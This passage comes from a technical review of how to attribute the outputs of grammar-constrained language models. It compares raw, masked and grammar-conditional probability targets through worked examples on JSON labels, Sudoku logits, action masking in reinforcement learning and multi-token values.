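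Language models can run into this without any tampering. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes that GPT-2's raw logit for a target token is around −100. If a method's scores must add up to the logit, they mostly explain that arbitrary offset. The paper subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary, or uses the difference between two tokens where there is a natural alternative. Subtracting the average removes the offset but ignores the mask, and under a strict grammar nearly all the tokens in the average are forbidden. In the worked example, the centered logit gives r and f equal scores of 0.67.

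A raw logit also misses inputs that act only by lowering the logits of other tokens. Suppose a prompt says "no greeting", which only lowers the logit of `Sure`. The raw logit of `positive` doesn't change, so the phrase gets no credit. It also gets none under log q, but it gets a positive score under log p. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which attributes logits to a model's internal components, acknowledges a related limitation, that stopping at the logit misses mechanisms that suppress tokens.

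The choice of score affects which inputs get credit even without a grammar. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to answers from OLMoE-1B-7B on 120 factual questions and ranked the prompt tokens by importance. The rankings for the logit and the log-probability had a correlation of 0.57 and shared 60% of their top five tokens on average. The rankings for the log-probability and the plain probability had a lower correlation, 0.47, although both scores put the model's possible outputs in the same order. Their input rankings can differ because Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path. At each point the two gradients differ only by the factor p(y), which cannot change the ranking at that point, but p(y) varies along the path. The answers were unconstrained, so these figures measure the effect of the softmax but not that of the mask.

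Work on images gives no rule for choosing between logits and probabilities. Lerma and Lucas generally favor softmax probabilities, particularly for Integrated Gradients, and suggest that logits may suit methods such as Grad-CAM, whose gradients can vanish when the model is nearly certain. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* reports the opposite in its tests. Methods that integrate gradients did better with logits, and the Grad-CAM family did better with probabilities.

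### Forced tokens and near-certain ones

For a forced token, q(y) is always 1, so log q(y) is always 0 and gradients, Integrated Gradients and deletion all give zero attribution. The attribution of log p(y) then comes entirely from log Z. If the schema requires an opening brace, for example, explaining log p shows which parts of the prompt made the model more likely to start with a brace, while explaining log q gives no part any credit because none could have changed the outcome.

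Away from this extreme, the valid mass limits how far the scores can differ. Add up the absolute values in the log Z column of the gradient table. The entries for the allowed tokens are all positive or zero and sum to 1 − Z, and those for the forbidden tokens also sum to 1 − Z in size. The logit gradient of log Z therefore has a total absolute size of

2(1 − Z).

In the worked example this is 0.84. It shrinks to zero as Z approaches 1, so the raw and constrained scores may give the same explanation for a model whose output nearly always fits the format.

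That conclusion is wrong, because the gradient of log p can be just as small. Its total absolute size is 2(1 − p(y)), by the same sum. For example, a token might have a raw probability of 0.98, with 0.001 on one other allowed token and 0.019 spread over forbidden tokens. Z is then 0.981, and the logit gradient of log Z has a total size of only 0.038, but the total is 0.040 for log p and about 0.002 for log q. Almost all of what log p measures here is how the token compares with forbidden tokens.

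Suppose that a review word raises only the chosen token's logit, and a format instruction lowers only the forbidden tokens' logits, each at a rate of 1. The review word scores 0.020 under log p and 0.001 under log q, while the format instruction scores 0.019 and 0. Heat maps usually scale colors to the largest score, so the log p map would show both at nearly equal brightness, and the log q map would show only the review word.

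How much the two explanations differ depends on the share of the probability outside the chosen token that falls on forbidden tokens, which is (1 − Z) / (1 − p(y)). Here it is 95%. If the chosen token had a probability of 0.5 and the allowed rival 0.481, Z would still be 0.981, but the share would be below 4% and the two explanations would typically be close.

A low valid mass doesn't guarantee disagreement about a particular word either. Rearranging the same formulas gives

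gradient of log Z = (1 − Z) × (average effect on allowed logits − average effect on forbidden logits),

with the allowed tokens weighted by q and the forbidden ones by their raw probabilities. If a word raises both groups by the same average amount, its score is zero however small Z is.

The small numbers for near-certain tokens are also a known problem in training-data attribution, which traces a model's outputs to its training examples. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) shows that the gradient of the log-probability shrinks in proportion to 1 − p(y) as the output's probability, p(y), approaches 1. The paper's alternative is the log-odds, log(p(y) / (1 − p(y))), whose gradient does not vanish.

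Log-odds drop the factor in front and keep the comparison with the rivals. For the token with probability 0.98, the review word scores 1 on both the raw and the masked log-odds, while the format instruction scores 0.95 on the raw log-odds and 0 on the masked. The scores are now large enough to read, but they still disagree about the format instruction. Masked log-odds are undefined for a forced token, because it has no rivals left to compare it with.

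### Comparing two allowed tokens

The disagreement disappears if the target is a comparison between two tokens that the grammar allows. For allowed tokens a and b, both masked log-probabilities contain the same log Z, which cancels in the subtraction:

log q(a) − log q(b) = log p(a) − log p(b) = ℓ(a) − ℓ(b).

In the worked example, the difference between `positive` and `negative` gives r a score of 1 and f a score of 0, both before and after the mask. In the tilted version, f gets −1 both times. The offset that affects single logits also cancels, since it is the same for both tokens.

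Z does not cancel in this way for plain probabilities. The difference q(a) − q(b) is p(a) − p(b) divided by Z, which depends on the input. In the original example, the gradients of p(`positive`) − p(`negative`) are 0.31 for r and 0.23 for f before masking, and 0.39 and 0 after masking. This matters in practice because Sarti and colleagues list a difference in probabilities as the target for contrastive questions.

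Social scientists have studied explanations of this kind independently of work on grammars. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of that research, describes why-questions as comparisons between a fact, which happened, and a foil, which did not. People choose an explanation by looking at how the two cases differ.

Yin and Neubig (2022) applied the idea to language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. They argued that predicting a single token involves many decisions, including part of speech, tense and meaning, and that ordinary attribution lumps together the evidence for all of them. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Ordinary attribution usually gives the most credit to the last word, "from", which mainly signals that a verb ending in "-ing" comes next. Explaining why the model predicts "barking" rather than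 "crying" gives the credit to "dog", while using "walking" as the alternative gives it to "stop".

Three methods have been adapted to compare a target token with a foil. Gradient × input subtracts the model's output for the foil from its output for the target, then takes the gradient. The gradient-norm version also subtracts before computing the gradient's length, so if the outputs are logits, a mask that allows both tokens leaves even this unsigned score unchanged. For deletion, the score is the fall in the target's output minus the fall in the foil's.

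To test the methods, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences in which one word determines which sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, the word "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". Across 12 such patterns and two models, contrastive scores matched this known evidence better overall than ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random ones. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the evidence and the predicted word. This is encouraging for JSON, where the token just before a value is usually punctuation and the evidence is farther back, in the prompt.

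The benefit to human readers was smaller. Ten graduate students made 4,000 guesses about which of two words GPT-2 had favored. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. With deletion-based explanations, the contrastive version raised accuracy from 63.1% to 64.6%.

Later methods often use the logit difference directly, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) does. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared it with two other targets when attributing outputs to a model's internal parts. These were the log-probability of the correct token and a "soft accuracy", which passes the logit difference through a sigmoid. For two tokens, that sigmoid equals the masked probability under a grammar that allows only those two. The logit difference generally scored best on both of the paper's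 measures, but the paper's standard evaluation also relies on logit differences, which may have given that target an advantage.

### Choosing the foil

A contrastive target requires choosing a foil (the alternative to compare against) instead of a distribution, and different foils can credit different words. *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example "Amanda was respected by some", followed by "waitresses". The word "some" explains why the model chose the plural over "waitress", and "respected" explains why it chose a person over "pictures". *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that people often leave the foil unstated. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" is a good explanation if the alternative was drinking nothing, but a poor one if it was tea.

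In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, a study of model errors, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed procedure for finding foils. They located the first token at which an output went wrong, then looked for the highest-ranked alternative that would correct the output if it replaced that token. They also required a logit difference above 1, partly because running the same model at different numerical precision can shift such differences by about 0.5.

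These conditions ruled out most cases. Usable pairs remained for 17% of the failures on a benchmark of long agent tasks and 41% on mathematics problems. On the agent tasks and on a test of following instructions, the main obstacle was the lack of a suitable foil. When Tan and colleagues tried other plausible foils on 12 cases, an average of 7.5 of the ten most influential tokens stayed the same, so the exact choice of foil seemed to have a limited effect. But the sample was small, and all the foils were chosen as corrections of the same error. By contrast, the evidence changes completely between the foils "waitress" and "pictures", which differ from "waitresses" in unrelated ways.

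A schema with a fixed list of values supplies the foils, which makes this search much easier. For the battery review, the only alternatives to `positive` are `negative` and `neutral`. If only two tokens are allowed, log q needs no separate foil. Its gradient is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by 1 − q(y), so it ranks the inputs in the same order. With three or more, log q combines the comparisons, weighting each by the probability of the alternative, which can hide the comparison a user cares about. Values that span several tokens need more care, because two of them may begin with the same token.

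The best foil for a person is sometimes the answer they expected rather than the most probable alternative. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) explained a system's exercise recommendations by contrasting them with the choices laypeople would probably make, as predicted by a simple model. Similarly, a reader who expected `negative` for a review about a dead battery would want to know why the output wasn't `negative`, even if the model gave `neutral` a higher probability.

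When the foil is a token the grammar forbids, the scores explain the choice of format rather than the choice of label. For example, the difference between the logits of `positive` and `Sure` gives scores of 1 for the review word and 2 for the instruction. The instruction scores higher because it makes a label competitive with a chatty opening. This comparison can't be made with the constrained distribution q, because log q of a forbidden token is minus infinity.

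Tan and colleagues describe a format question of this kind in unconstrained text. A prompt asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma where " and" would have been correct. Comparing the two tokens showed that the model had given the no-comma instruction too little weight. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the instruction had a clear negative score, meaning that it counted against the comma. A grammar that banned commas would have prevented the error in both models, and the difference between them would then be visible only in the comma's raw logit.

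## Do the logits of forbidden tokens mean anything?

Comparing two models by the logit of a forbidden comma assumes that the logits of forbidden tokens carry information. The decoder discards these logits, so they could take any value without changing the output. Whether they mean anything depends largely on how the model was trained.

### A schema with no room for "unknown"

Suppose someone asks whether a warranty covers water damage, and the warranty doesn't mention water. The schema allows only `yes` and `no`, but the model's raw probabilities are 0.90 for `unknown`, 0.06 for `yes` and 0.04 for `no`. The valid mass Z is 0.1, so the masked probability of `yes` is 0.06 / 0.1 = 0.6, and greedy decoding answers `yes`.

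A model with raw probabilities of 0.60 for `yes` and 0.40 for `no` would have the same masked distribution. So q doesn't distinguish this model, which leans toward `yes`, from one that would nearly always write `unknown` without the mask.

An attribution to q has the same limitation. Suppose the warranty contains the sentence "Other terms may apply", which raises the logit of `unknown` at a rate of 1 and doesn't change the logits of `yes` and `no`. The sentence's gradient score is −0.90 for both log p(`yes`) and log p(`no`), because it takes probability from both tokens. Its score is zero for both log q(`yes`) and log q(`no`). Someone who explained only q would conclude that the sentence had no effect, although it helped make the model likely to abstain.

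The figure of 0.90 is the probability that the model would write `unknown` next without the mask at this step. It is not the probability that the model would have abstained without a grammar, because the decoder has already written something like `{"answer": "` by this point, and the unconstrained model might have started with a sentence instead.

The 0.90 also doesn't prove that the model is unsure about the warranty. If the prompt doesn't list the permitted values, the model may be following a common labeling scheme that includes `unknown`. Adding the list to the prompt and measuring Z again would help distinguish these two explanations. Other forbidden tokens are harder to interpret than `unknown`. For example, if `The` has a high probability, it could be the start of "The warranty covers it" or "The warranty doesn't say".

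Raw probabilities can also show where a constrained output went wrong. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from translation into sign-language glosses, which are written labels for signs. Greedy decoding under a grammar began a gloss with `THE`, which had a raw probability of 0.82. As in the `mixed_signals` example, the mask then forced the model to finish the gloss as `THEREFORE-DESC`, although the remaining tokens had almost no raw probability. This happened twice in one sentence and accounted for most of the output's negative log-probability. The problem is not visible in the masked probabilities because they are relative only to other permitted endings.

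But a high raw probability doesn't make an output good. Beam search keeps several partial outputs and returns the most probable one. For the same sentence, it avoided `THEREFORE-DESC` but replaced three content words with a generic placeholder. The original model gave this output an average log-probability of −1.02 per token, almost the same as the −0.98 it gave the correct translation. The output scored only 11 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct translation.

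### Illegal digits in a Sudoku model

The logits of forbidden tokens may reflect the rules of a format if the model has learned them. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a small transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles by writing one placement at a time, with a token for each of the 729 combinations of row, column and digit. They used ordinary next-token prediction and did not mask illegal moves during training. The model solved 97.5% of test puzzles.

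Some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between positions, specialize in particular rows, columns or boxes. Each of these heads lowers the logits for placing a digit in its region if the digit is already there, and raises them if the digit is missing.

To test this, Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the output of each of three heads with its average over 1,280 puzzles. They measured how the logits of illegal placements changed in the head's own region and in a region of the same type that the head doesn't cover.

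| Head's region | Change in illegal logits there | Change in the control region |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

In this model, the forbidden logits reflect the rules. An attribution method that divides credit among the model's parts would miss some of this if its target covered only legal moves. The mask removes illegal placements whatever the heads do, so the heads would get no credit for suppressing them. They could still get credit for promoting missing digits, as long as this helped the chosen move more than the other legal moves. These conclusions about credit follow from the definitions of the two targets; the experiment measured logits and did not compare attributions.

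An explanation of why the masked system chose one legal move over another should give the suppression no credit, because the mask would have blocked the illegal moves anyway. But giving it no credit is misleading if the question is whether the model has learned the rules.

A single forbidden logit is easy to misread in the same model. Its last layer contains 91 neurons that each respond when only one digit can go in a particular cell. An active neuron raises the logits of all nine digits in that cell by nearly the same amount, although eight of them are illegal. Explaining one illegal digit's raw logit would therefore make the neuron appear to promote an illegal move, but the shared increase nearly cancels when that logit is compared with the correct digit's.

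A model's internal activations can also provide evidence that it has learned the rules. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on these activations. In the middle layers, the probes identified perfectly which digits were present in each row, column and box. Editing the activations to indicate that the next digit was already present lowered its logit by about 25 at the most sensitive layer and changed the model's top prediction more than 99% of the time. Researchers can test a masked system in the same way, without interpreting the logits that its mask discards.

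### Training with a mask

The Sudoku model learned to suppress illegal digits because its training penalized any probability it gave them. A mask applied during training removes that penalty. Huang and Ontañón studied masking during training in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020). They worked in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error. Policy gradient algorithms adjust the agent's weights to make an action more probable when a high reward follows it.

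Their example has four actions with equal logits, the third of which is invalid. The agent chooses the first and receives a reward of 1. The table shows the resulting gradient for each logit.

| Update | Action 1 (chosen) | Action 2 | Action 3 (invalid) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| With a mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

These are the gradients of log p and log q, used here to change the model rather than explain it. Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked update is a valid policy gradient for the masked agent, but it gives no direct signal to the logit of an action that is invalid in the current state.

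As a result, an illegal action can end up with a higher logit than a legal one without being preferred in any useful sense. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026), which applies masking to factory schedules, derives the same zero gradient and notes that training penalizes a legal action that turns out badly, while an illegal action receives no such penalty.

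In the warranty example, suppose the training objective depends only on q, and a change in the weights adds 3 to the logits of both `yes` and `no`. Their masked probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4, so the objective doesn't change. But Z rises from 0.10 to 0.69, and the raw probability of `unknown` falls from 0.90 to 0.31. That probability could therefore change a lot during training without affecting the training scores.

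In practice these logits aren't completely arbitrary, because an action that is invalid in one state may be valid in another, and the network uses the same weights for both. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, examined how well agents distinguish such states in exploration games. With masked training, the network's internal features for states where an action was valid correlated at about 0.8 with those for states where it was invalid. Training the network to predict validity as well reduced this to about 0.4. The agent scored 43.2 when it used those predictions as the mask and 43.9 with the true mask. The network could therefore learn which actions were valid, but masked training alone provided little training signal for this.

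Huang and Ontañón also tested removing the mask after training. Their agents gathered resources in a simple strategy game, and the mask limited which units they could select. Agents earned an average reward of 40 on every map with the mask, but only 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest without it. On the largest map, the unmasked agents tried to select a nonexistent unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps.

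Even so, the agents did much better than chance. A random choice on the largest map would select a valid unit only 0.34% of the time, or less than once per game. The logits evidently held some useful information, though not necessarily knowledge of the rules. Each game started with the same few units near the same resources, so the agents may just have learned which locations tended to bring rewards.

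Training without a mask has a different problem. Take an agent that must walk down a corridor to a staircase. The action "descend" is invalid at every step until it arrives, so each update lowers its logit. Because the network shares its weights across states, the logit also falls at the staircase, before the agent has ever reached it. Zabounidis and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the action's probability there is at most

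e^(−K) / n,

where n is the number of actions and K is the total downward push so far. The bound holds when the agent's features for the corridor and the staircase overlap enough.

A low logit for a forbidden action may therefore mean only that the action is rarely valid, not that the model recognizes it as invalid in the current state. To tell the difference, you can compare the action's logit in states where it is valid and states where it isn't. The Sudoku heads do well on this kind of check, since they lower a digit's logits when the digit is already in their region and raise them when it is missing.

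### Delivery routes with and without a mask

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) examines how masked training affects explanations of neural networks that plan delivery routes. The networks repeatedly choose the next customer, subject to limits such as vehicle capacity and delivery windows. The study covers six variants, which combine three network designs with two ways of handling the limits.

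The hard-mask variants could choose only customers that the vehicle could serve within the limits. The recourse variants masked only customers already visited. They could break the other limits during training but were penalized for it, so they had to learn those limits.

Afifi explained the choices with three attribution methods: gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input. All three gave a larger share of the credit to a group of inputs that includes the current state of the route in recourse variants than in hard-mask variants. The difference was about 7 to 11 percentage points with the first two methods and about 20 with DeepLIFT.

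The study also searched for counterfactuals, small changes to a delivery problem that would change the decision. One kind makes an infeasible customer feasible, for instance by extending a delivery window or increasing the vehicle's capacity. For each decision, the search used gradients to estimate how large a change was needed, then tested the three smallest candidates.

The search found changes that restored feasibility at a rate of 0.03 to 0.06 for recourse variants and 0.00 for all three hard-mask variants. This difference alone means little, because the mask had removed every infeasible customer the search could have worked on. Afifi therefore widened the hard-mask variants' pool to include all unvisited customers, feasible or not. The rate stayed at 0.00, so Afifi attributed the difference to the trained policy rather than the mask.

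This supports the idea that masked training changes what we can infer from forbidden logits, but the explanation for the zero is incomplete. According to Afifi, the hard-mask variants never learned to give infeasible customers meaningful logits, so the best alternative to the chosen customer was almost always feasible. But there is no particular reason for logits to be low if training hasn't shaped them. If infeasible customers almost never came second, something must have kept their logits down, possibly information about feasibility. Comparing the logits of feasible and infeasible customers directly would help to settle this.

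Other differences between the variants could also have contributed. The recourse networks received extra inputs, such as remaining capacity and spare time, that would have helped them learn the limits. Afifi notes that the reported rates are lower bounds, because only three candidates were tested per decision.

The study's main limitation for choosing between p and q is that it compared models with different training instead of explaining the same decision by the same model with both targets. Its results show why someone should know how a model was trained before interpreting its forbidden logits, but not how much the raw and masked explanations of a given decision would differ.

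### What this means for language models

Language models are usually pretrained without a grammar mask, so training also adjusts the logits of tokens that a grammar might later forbid. A pretrained model's logits for forbidden tokens should therefore resemble those of the Sudoku model more than those of a hard-mask route planner. This is an inference from the training method, and the Sudoku result supports it only to a limited extent because it comes from one small model and one type of puzzle.

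Fine-tuning can change this, depending on where training applies the mask. Tuccio and colleagues' method, GrammarRL, uses reinforcement learning to adapt a model to a grammar. The model generates outputs under the mask, but the training update uses their raw probabilities. Tuccio and colleagues explain that masked probabilities would hide that some valid outputs were unlikely under the model.

Huang and Ontañón had tested the same combination in their strategy game and called it "naive" masking. In their four-action example, the agent can never choose the invalid third action, but the update still lowers its logit, with a gradient of −0.25. On the largest map, naive masking earned nearly as much reward as ordinary masking (38.5 compared with 40), but the agent's behavior changed much more sharply between updates, and learning the task took 49% of the training time instead of 18%.

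GrammarRL raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over greedy decoding with a mask, across three tasks and three sizes of Llama model. Its reward combines two measures computed by the original model: how probable the output is given the input, and how well the input can be reconstructed from the output. When trained on the first measure alone, a one-billion-parameter model left empty 24% of the fields that should have contained a name, compared with 9% before training. An empty field is always valid, and the original model evidently assigned it a high probability. This is another case where a high raw probability doesn't show that an answer is sensible.

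GrammarRL uses raw probabilities, but its rewards directly train forbidden logits only where the valid outputs it compares differ. For each input, it takes four valid outputs and scores each relative to the other three, so the scores add up to zero. If all four start with the same brace, their effects on the brace's probability cancel. The rewards then don't directly change the model's preference between a brace and "Sure, here is the JSON", although training may still change it through shared weights or the penalty that keeps the model close to the original. The update formula implies this pattern, but the gains in task scores don't show how far the forbidden logits moved.

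Some training applies the mask when computing the update. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) trains a model that picks a conversational strategy from a fixed list of labels and then writes a reply. The update computes the strategy label's probability over the permitted labels only, and the reply's token probabilities over the full vocabulary. The loss excludes tokens that the format forces.

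If someone later applies a grammar to the replies of a model trained this way, the raw probabilities of the blocked tokens will reflect training over the full vocabulary. At the strategy label, they may instead be left over from pretraining or have drifted during fine-tuning. Measuring Z at the label step on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning would show whether the balance between allowed and forbidden tokens had shifted. If it had, an explanation of log p at that step could credit words for a change that the training was not meant to produce.

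## How does the choice play out across a whole JSON object or program?

A JSON object or a program contains many tokens, and a person who asks for an explanation usually means the whole output or one field of it. Logarithms make it easy to go from one token to many, because they turn products of probabilities into sums. For a complete valid output y of n tokens, the definitions of the masked and grammar-conditional distributions give

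log q(y) = log p(y) − (log Z₁ + log Z₂ + … + log Zₙ)

log p*(y) = log p(y) − log P(valid | input).

P(valid | input) is the total raw probability of all valid outputs, written this way because it changes with the prompt.

If you compare two valid outputs, P(valid | input) cancels, so p and p* give each input the same score. The masked distribution q generally gives a different score, because the two outputs pass through different steps with different valid masses. Raw and masked scores agree when you compare two tokens allowed at the same step, because those tokens share a single Z.

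### The gradient of p*

The gradient of log P(valid | input) looks hard to compute because it involves every valid output. It turns out to be an average. The gradient of P(valid | input) is the sum of the gradients of p(y′) over all valid outputs y′, and each of those equals p(y′) times the gradient of log p(y′). Dividing by P(valid | input) turns the weights p(y′) into p*(y′). Therefore

gradient of log p*(y) = gradient of log p(y) − average gradient of log p(y′), with y′ drawn from p*.

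*Sample What You Say* (2026) proves the identities behind this step for gradients with respect to a model's weights, and the same algebra works for gradients with respect to its inputs. One of them is that the average gradient of log p over all the model's outputs, valid or not, is zero. So an explanation of log p also compares y with an average, taken over everything the model might write. An explanation of log p* compares y with other valid outputs. An explanation of log q compares each token with the tokens that the grammar allows at that step, given the part of y already written.

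We can estimate the average over p* by drawing valid outputs with rejection sampling, computing the gradient of log p for each, and taking the mean. *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (2021), a tutorial on models with intractable normalizing constants, uses samples in the same way to estimate the gradient of the constant's logarithm.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, use a similar estimate to train models that abstain when they would otherwise guess. Part of their objective is the log-probability that an output is not an error. Their algorithm samples outputs and averages the gradients of the acceptable ones with equal weight. If we define "acceptable" as "valid" and take the gradients with respect to the prompt, this average estimates the gradient of log P(valid | input). When acceptable outputs are rare, each one gets a large weight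 and the estimate becomes noisy, so they add a small constant to the denominator, which can reduce the noise while adding some bias.

There are two ways to waste fewer samples. If every valid output starts with the same forced tokens, their probability cancels out of p*, so sampling can start after `{"sentiment": "` instead of relying on the model to produce the opening brace. Another way is to sample from the masked decoder and weight each output by its product of valid masses, Z₁ × … × Zₙ, since p*(y) is proportional to q(y) times that product. Every sample is then used, though a few may carry nearly all the weight.

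Deletion doesn't need gradients. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a prompt token by the logarithm of the ratio of the response's raw probability with the token's information to its raw probability without it. The score for p* is this score minus the logarithm of the ratio of the validity rates with and without the token. If 400 of 1,000 unconstrained outputs are valid with a word in the prompt and 100 of 1,000 are valid without it, the amount to subtract is log 4, or 1.39.

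Integrated Gradients requires the most computation. p* changes along the path from the baseline to the real input, so the average needs fresh samples or new weights at every point.

### Five zeros

The grammar `00000 | 1(0|1)^4` shows how far the three explanations can diverge. Under this grammar, masking gives `00000` a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17. Suppose some input raises the logit of 0 at a rate of w at every step, and both tokens currently have a raw probability of 1/2. The table gives the input's gradient for three of the 17 valid strings.

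| Output | log p | log q | log p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| `00000` | 2.5w | 0.5w | 48w/17, about 2.8w |
| `10000` | 1.5w | 1.5w | 31w/17, about 1.8w |
| `11111` | −2.5w | −2.5w | −37w/17, about −2.2w |

Under log p, each 0 in `00000` contributes (1 − 1/2)w, or 0.5w, so the five zeros contribute 2.5w in total. Comparing the string with the average gives the same result, because it has five zeros and the average over all 32 strings is 2.5.

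Under log q, only the first token contributes, because the decoder could have written a 1 there. The input therefore gets 0.5w. The mask forces the other four zeros, so they would have appeared regardless of the input.

Under log p*, the comparison is with the 17 valid strings. The 16 that start with 1 contain two zeros on average, or 32 in total, and `00000` adds five more. The average is therefore 37/17 zeros per string, and the score is 5 − 37/17 = 48/17. This exceeds the raw score because the input also makes valid outputs less likely. Of the 16 strings that start with 0, 15 are invalid, so raising the logit of 0 lowers P(valid | input), and `00000` makes up a larger share of the remaining valid probability.

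The mask reverses the order of the first two rows. The input supports `00000` more strongly than `10000` by w under p and p*, but less strongly by w under q. The order also reverses for a larger change, such as an input that raises the probability of a 0 from 0.5 to 0.6. The raw probability of `00000` then grows by a factor of 2.5 and that of `10000` by 1.7. The masked decoder's probability of writing `00000` grows only from 0.5 to 0.6, a factor of 1.2, while that of `10000` still grows by a factor of 1.7.

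So "Did this input favor `00000` over `10000`?" has opposite answers for the model and for the decoder built on it.

### Attribution by field

Much of a JSON object is braces, keys and punctuation. Their log-probabilities are summed with those of the values, so they can dominate an explanation of log p(y).

This example reuses `{"sentiment": "positive"}`, with the battery review's probabilities for the label and invented probabilities for the other tokens. An instruction specifies JSON output and lists the three permitted labels. The instruction raises the required token's logit at a rate of 1 at each forced step, and it raises the logits of all three permitted labels equally at the label step. A favorable word in the review raises only the logit of `positive`, also at a rate of 1.

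| Token | Raw probability | Instruction, log p | Review word, log p | Instruction, log q | Review word, log q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `{"` | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `sentiment` | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `": "` | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `positive` | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.33 |
| `"}` | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| end of sequence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| whole output | | 2.50 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.33 |

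Over the whole output, the instruction gets more than three times as much credit as the review word under log p. Nearly three quarters of the instruction's credit comes from tokens the schema fixes, which contribute nothing under log q. The scores for log p* would match those for log q if the model were equally likely to close the object correctly after each label.

Explaining only the value removes most of the problem without changing the distribution. The instruction's score falls from 2.50 to 0.64, slightly below the review word's score. Masking then reduces the instruction's score to zero, because the instruction raised all three labels equally.

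*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a target that suits this purpose, the sum of raw log-probabilities over any chosen span of a stored response, such as a single field. The method replaces the words under study in the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens and divides the resulting change in the sum among those words. The scores are signed and add up to the total change, so a user can combine them by sentence or passage.

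Filtering punctuation from a heat map does not change the target being explained. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) excludes punctuation and formatting markers from the input tokens that can receive credit. Its target is still the raw log-probability of every output token, so a brace in the output would affect the scores of the remaining words.

If the schema contains free text, masking also fails to isolate the field of interest, and someone still has to choose that field by hand. A reasoning field might run to 300 tokens, and the grammar allows almost anything inside a string, so Z is often close to 1 and log q close to log p. Those 300 tokens can outweigh a one-word verdict whether the sum is over log p or log q.

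A schema often leaves the important choices open. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested ordering agents with a JSON schema that could require a list of items and a whole number for each quantity, but could not check whether the order was right. Adding the schema to a prompt changed the share of semantically correct outputs by between −1.7 and +4.3 percentage points for four models, and only the smallest model's gain, from 0% to 2%, was statistically clear. If a user wants to know why the agent ordered three coffees, the schema explains little more than why the quantity is a whole number.

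Both log p and log q are sums over tokens, so they can be split by field. We can split log p* by field too, but each part depends on what comes later. A field's part is its raw log-probability, plus the log of the model's chance of finishing validly after the field, minus the log of that chance before it. A word that makes the model likely to produce an invalid last field can therefore affect the first field's p* score.

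Fields also depend on one another. In `{"language": "French", "greeting": "Bonjour"}`, a mention of Paris in the prompt may have led to `French`, and `French` may then have made `Bonjour` nearly certain. If the earlier field is held fixed, Paris can get almost no credit for the greeting. Nguyen warns against a related mistake, the "self-attribution fallacy", which is to conclude that the prompt didn't matter because the credit went to the model's own earlier tokens. Those tokens can get more credit than the question.

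### Values that take several tokens

A label that spans several tokens complicates the choice of foil. Özgü and colleagues describe a language for bit operations in which the tokenizer splits the operator `bvand` into several tokens, starting with `b` and `v`. After those two, the grammar still allows `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`, and the next token determines the operator. An explanation of why the model chose `bvand` over `bvor` should compare `a` with `o` at the third token, because the two operators share the earlier tokens and the mask forces the rest of the spelling.

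With the sentiment labels, where a foil splits from the model's answer depends on the label. If `negative` and `neutral` both start with the token `ne` and the model answers `neutral`, the foil `positive` splits off at the first token and `negative` at the second. Explaining only the first token can mislead, because `ne` could begin either `negative` or `neutral`.

Suppose that without the word "died", the masked probabilities are 0.6 for `positive` and 0.2 each for `neutral` and `negative`, and that "died" triples the weight of `negative`. The odds of `ne` against `positive` double, so "died" gets a deletion score of +0.69 at the first token and appears to support `neutral` over `positive`. At the second token, the probability of finishing `neutral` halves from 1/2 to 1/4, which gives −0.69. The two scores correctly sum to zero, since "died" didn't change the odds between `neutral` and `positive`.

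Raw scores also include the probability of the tokens that complete a label after the split. In the `mixed_signals` example, the model gave `mixed` twice the probability of `positive`, but continued with `_signals` only 5% of the time. Suppose listing the permitted labels in the prompt raises that figure to 95% and changes nothing else. Under log p, the list gets a deletion score of log 19, or 2.94, for the output `mixed_signals`. Under log q, it gets zero, because with or without the list the decoder chooses `mixed` 67% of the time and the mask then forces `_signals`. Under p*, the label's probability rises from under 10% to 67%, because the weights are now 0.6 × 0.95 for `mixed` and 0.3 × 0.95 for `positive`.

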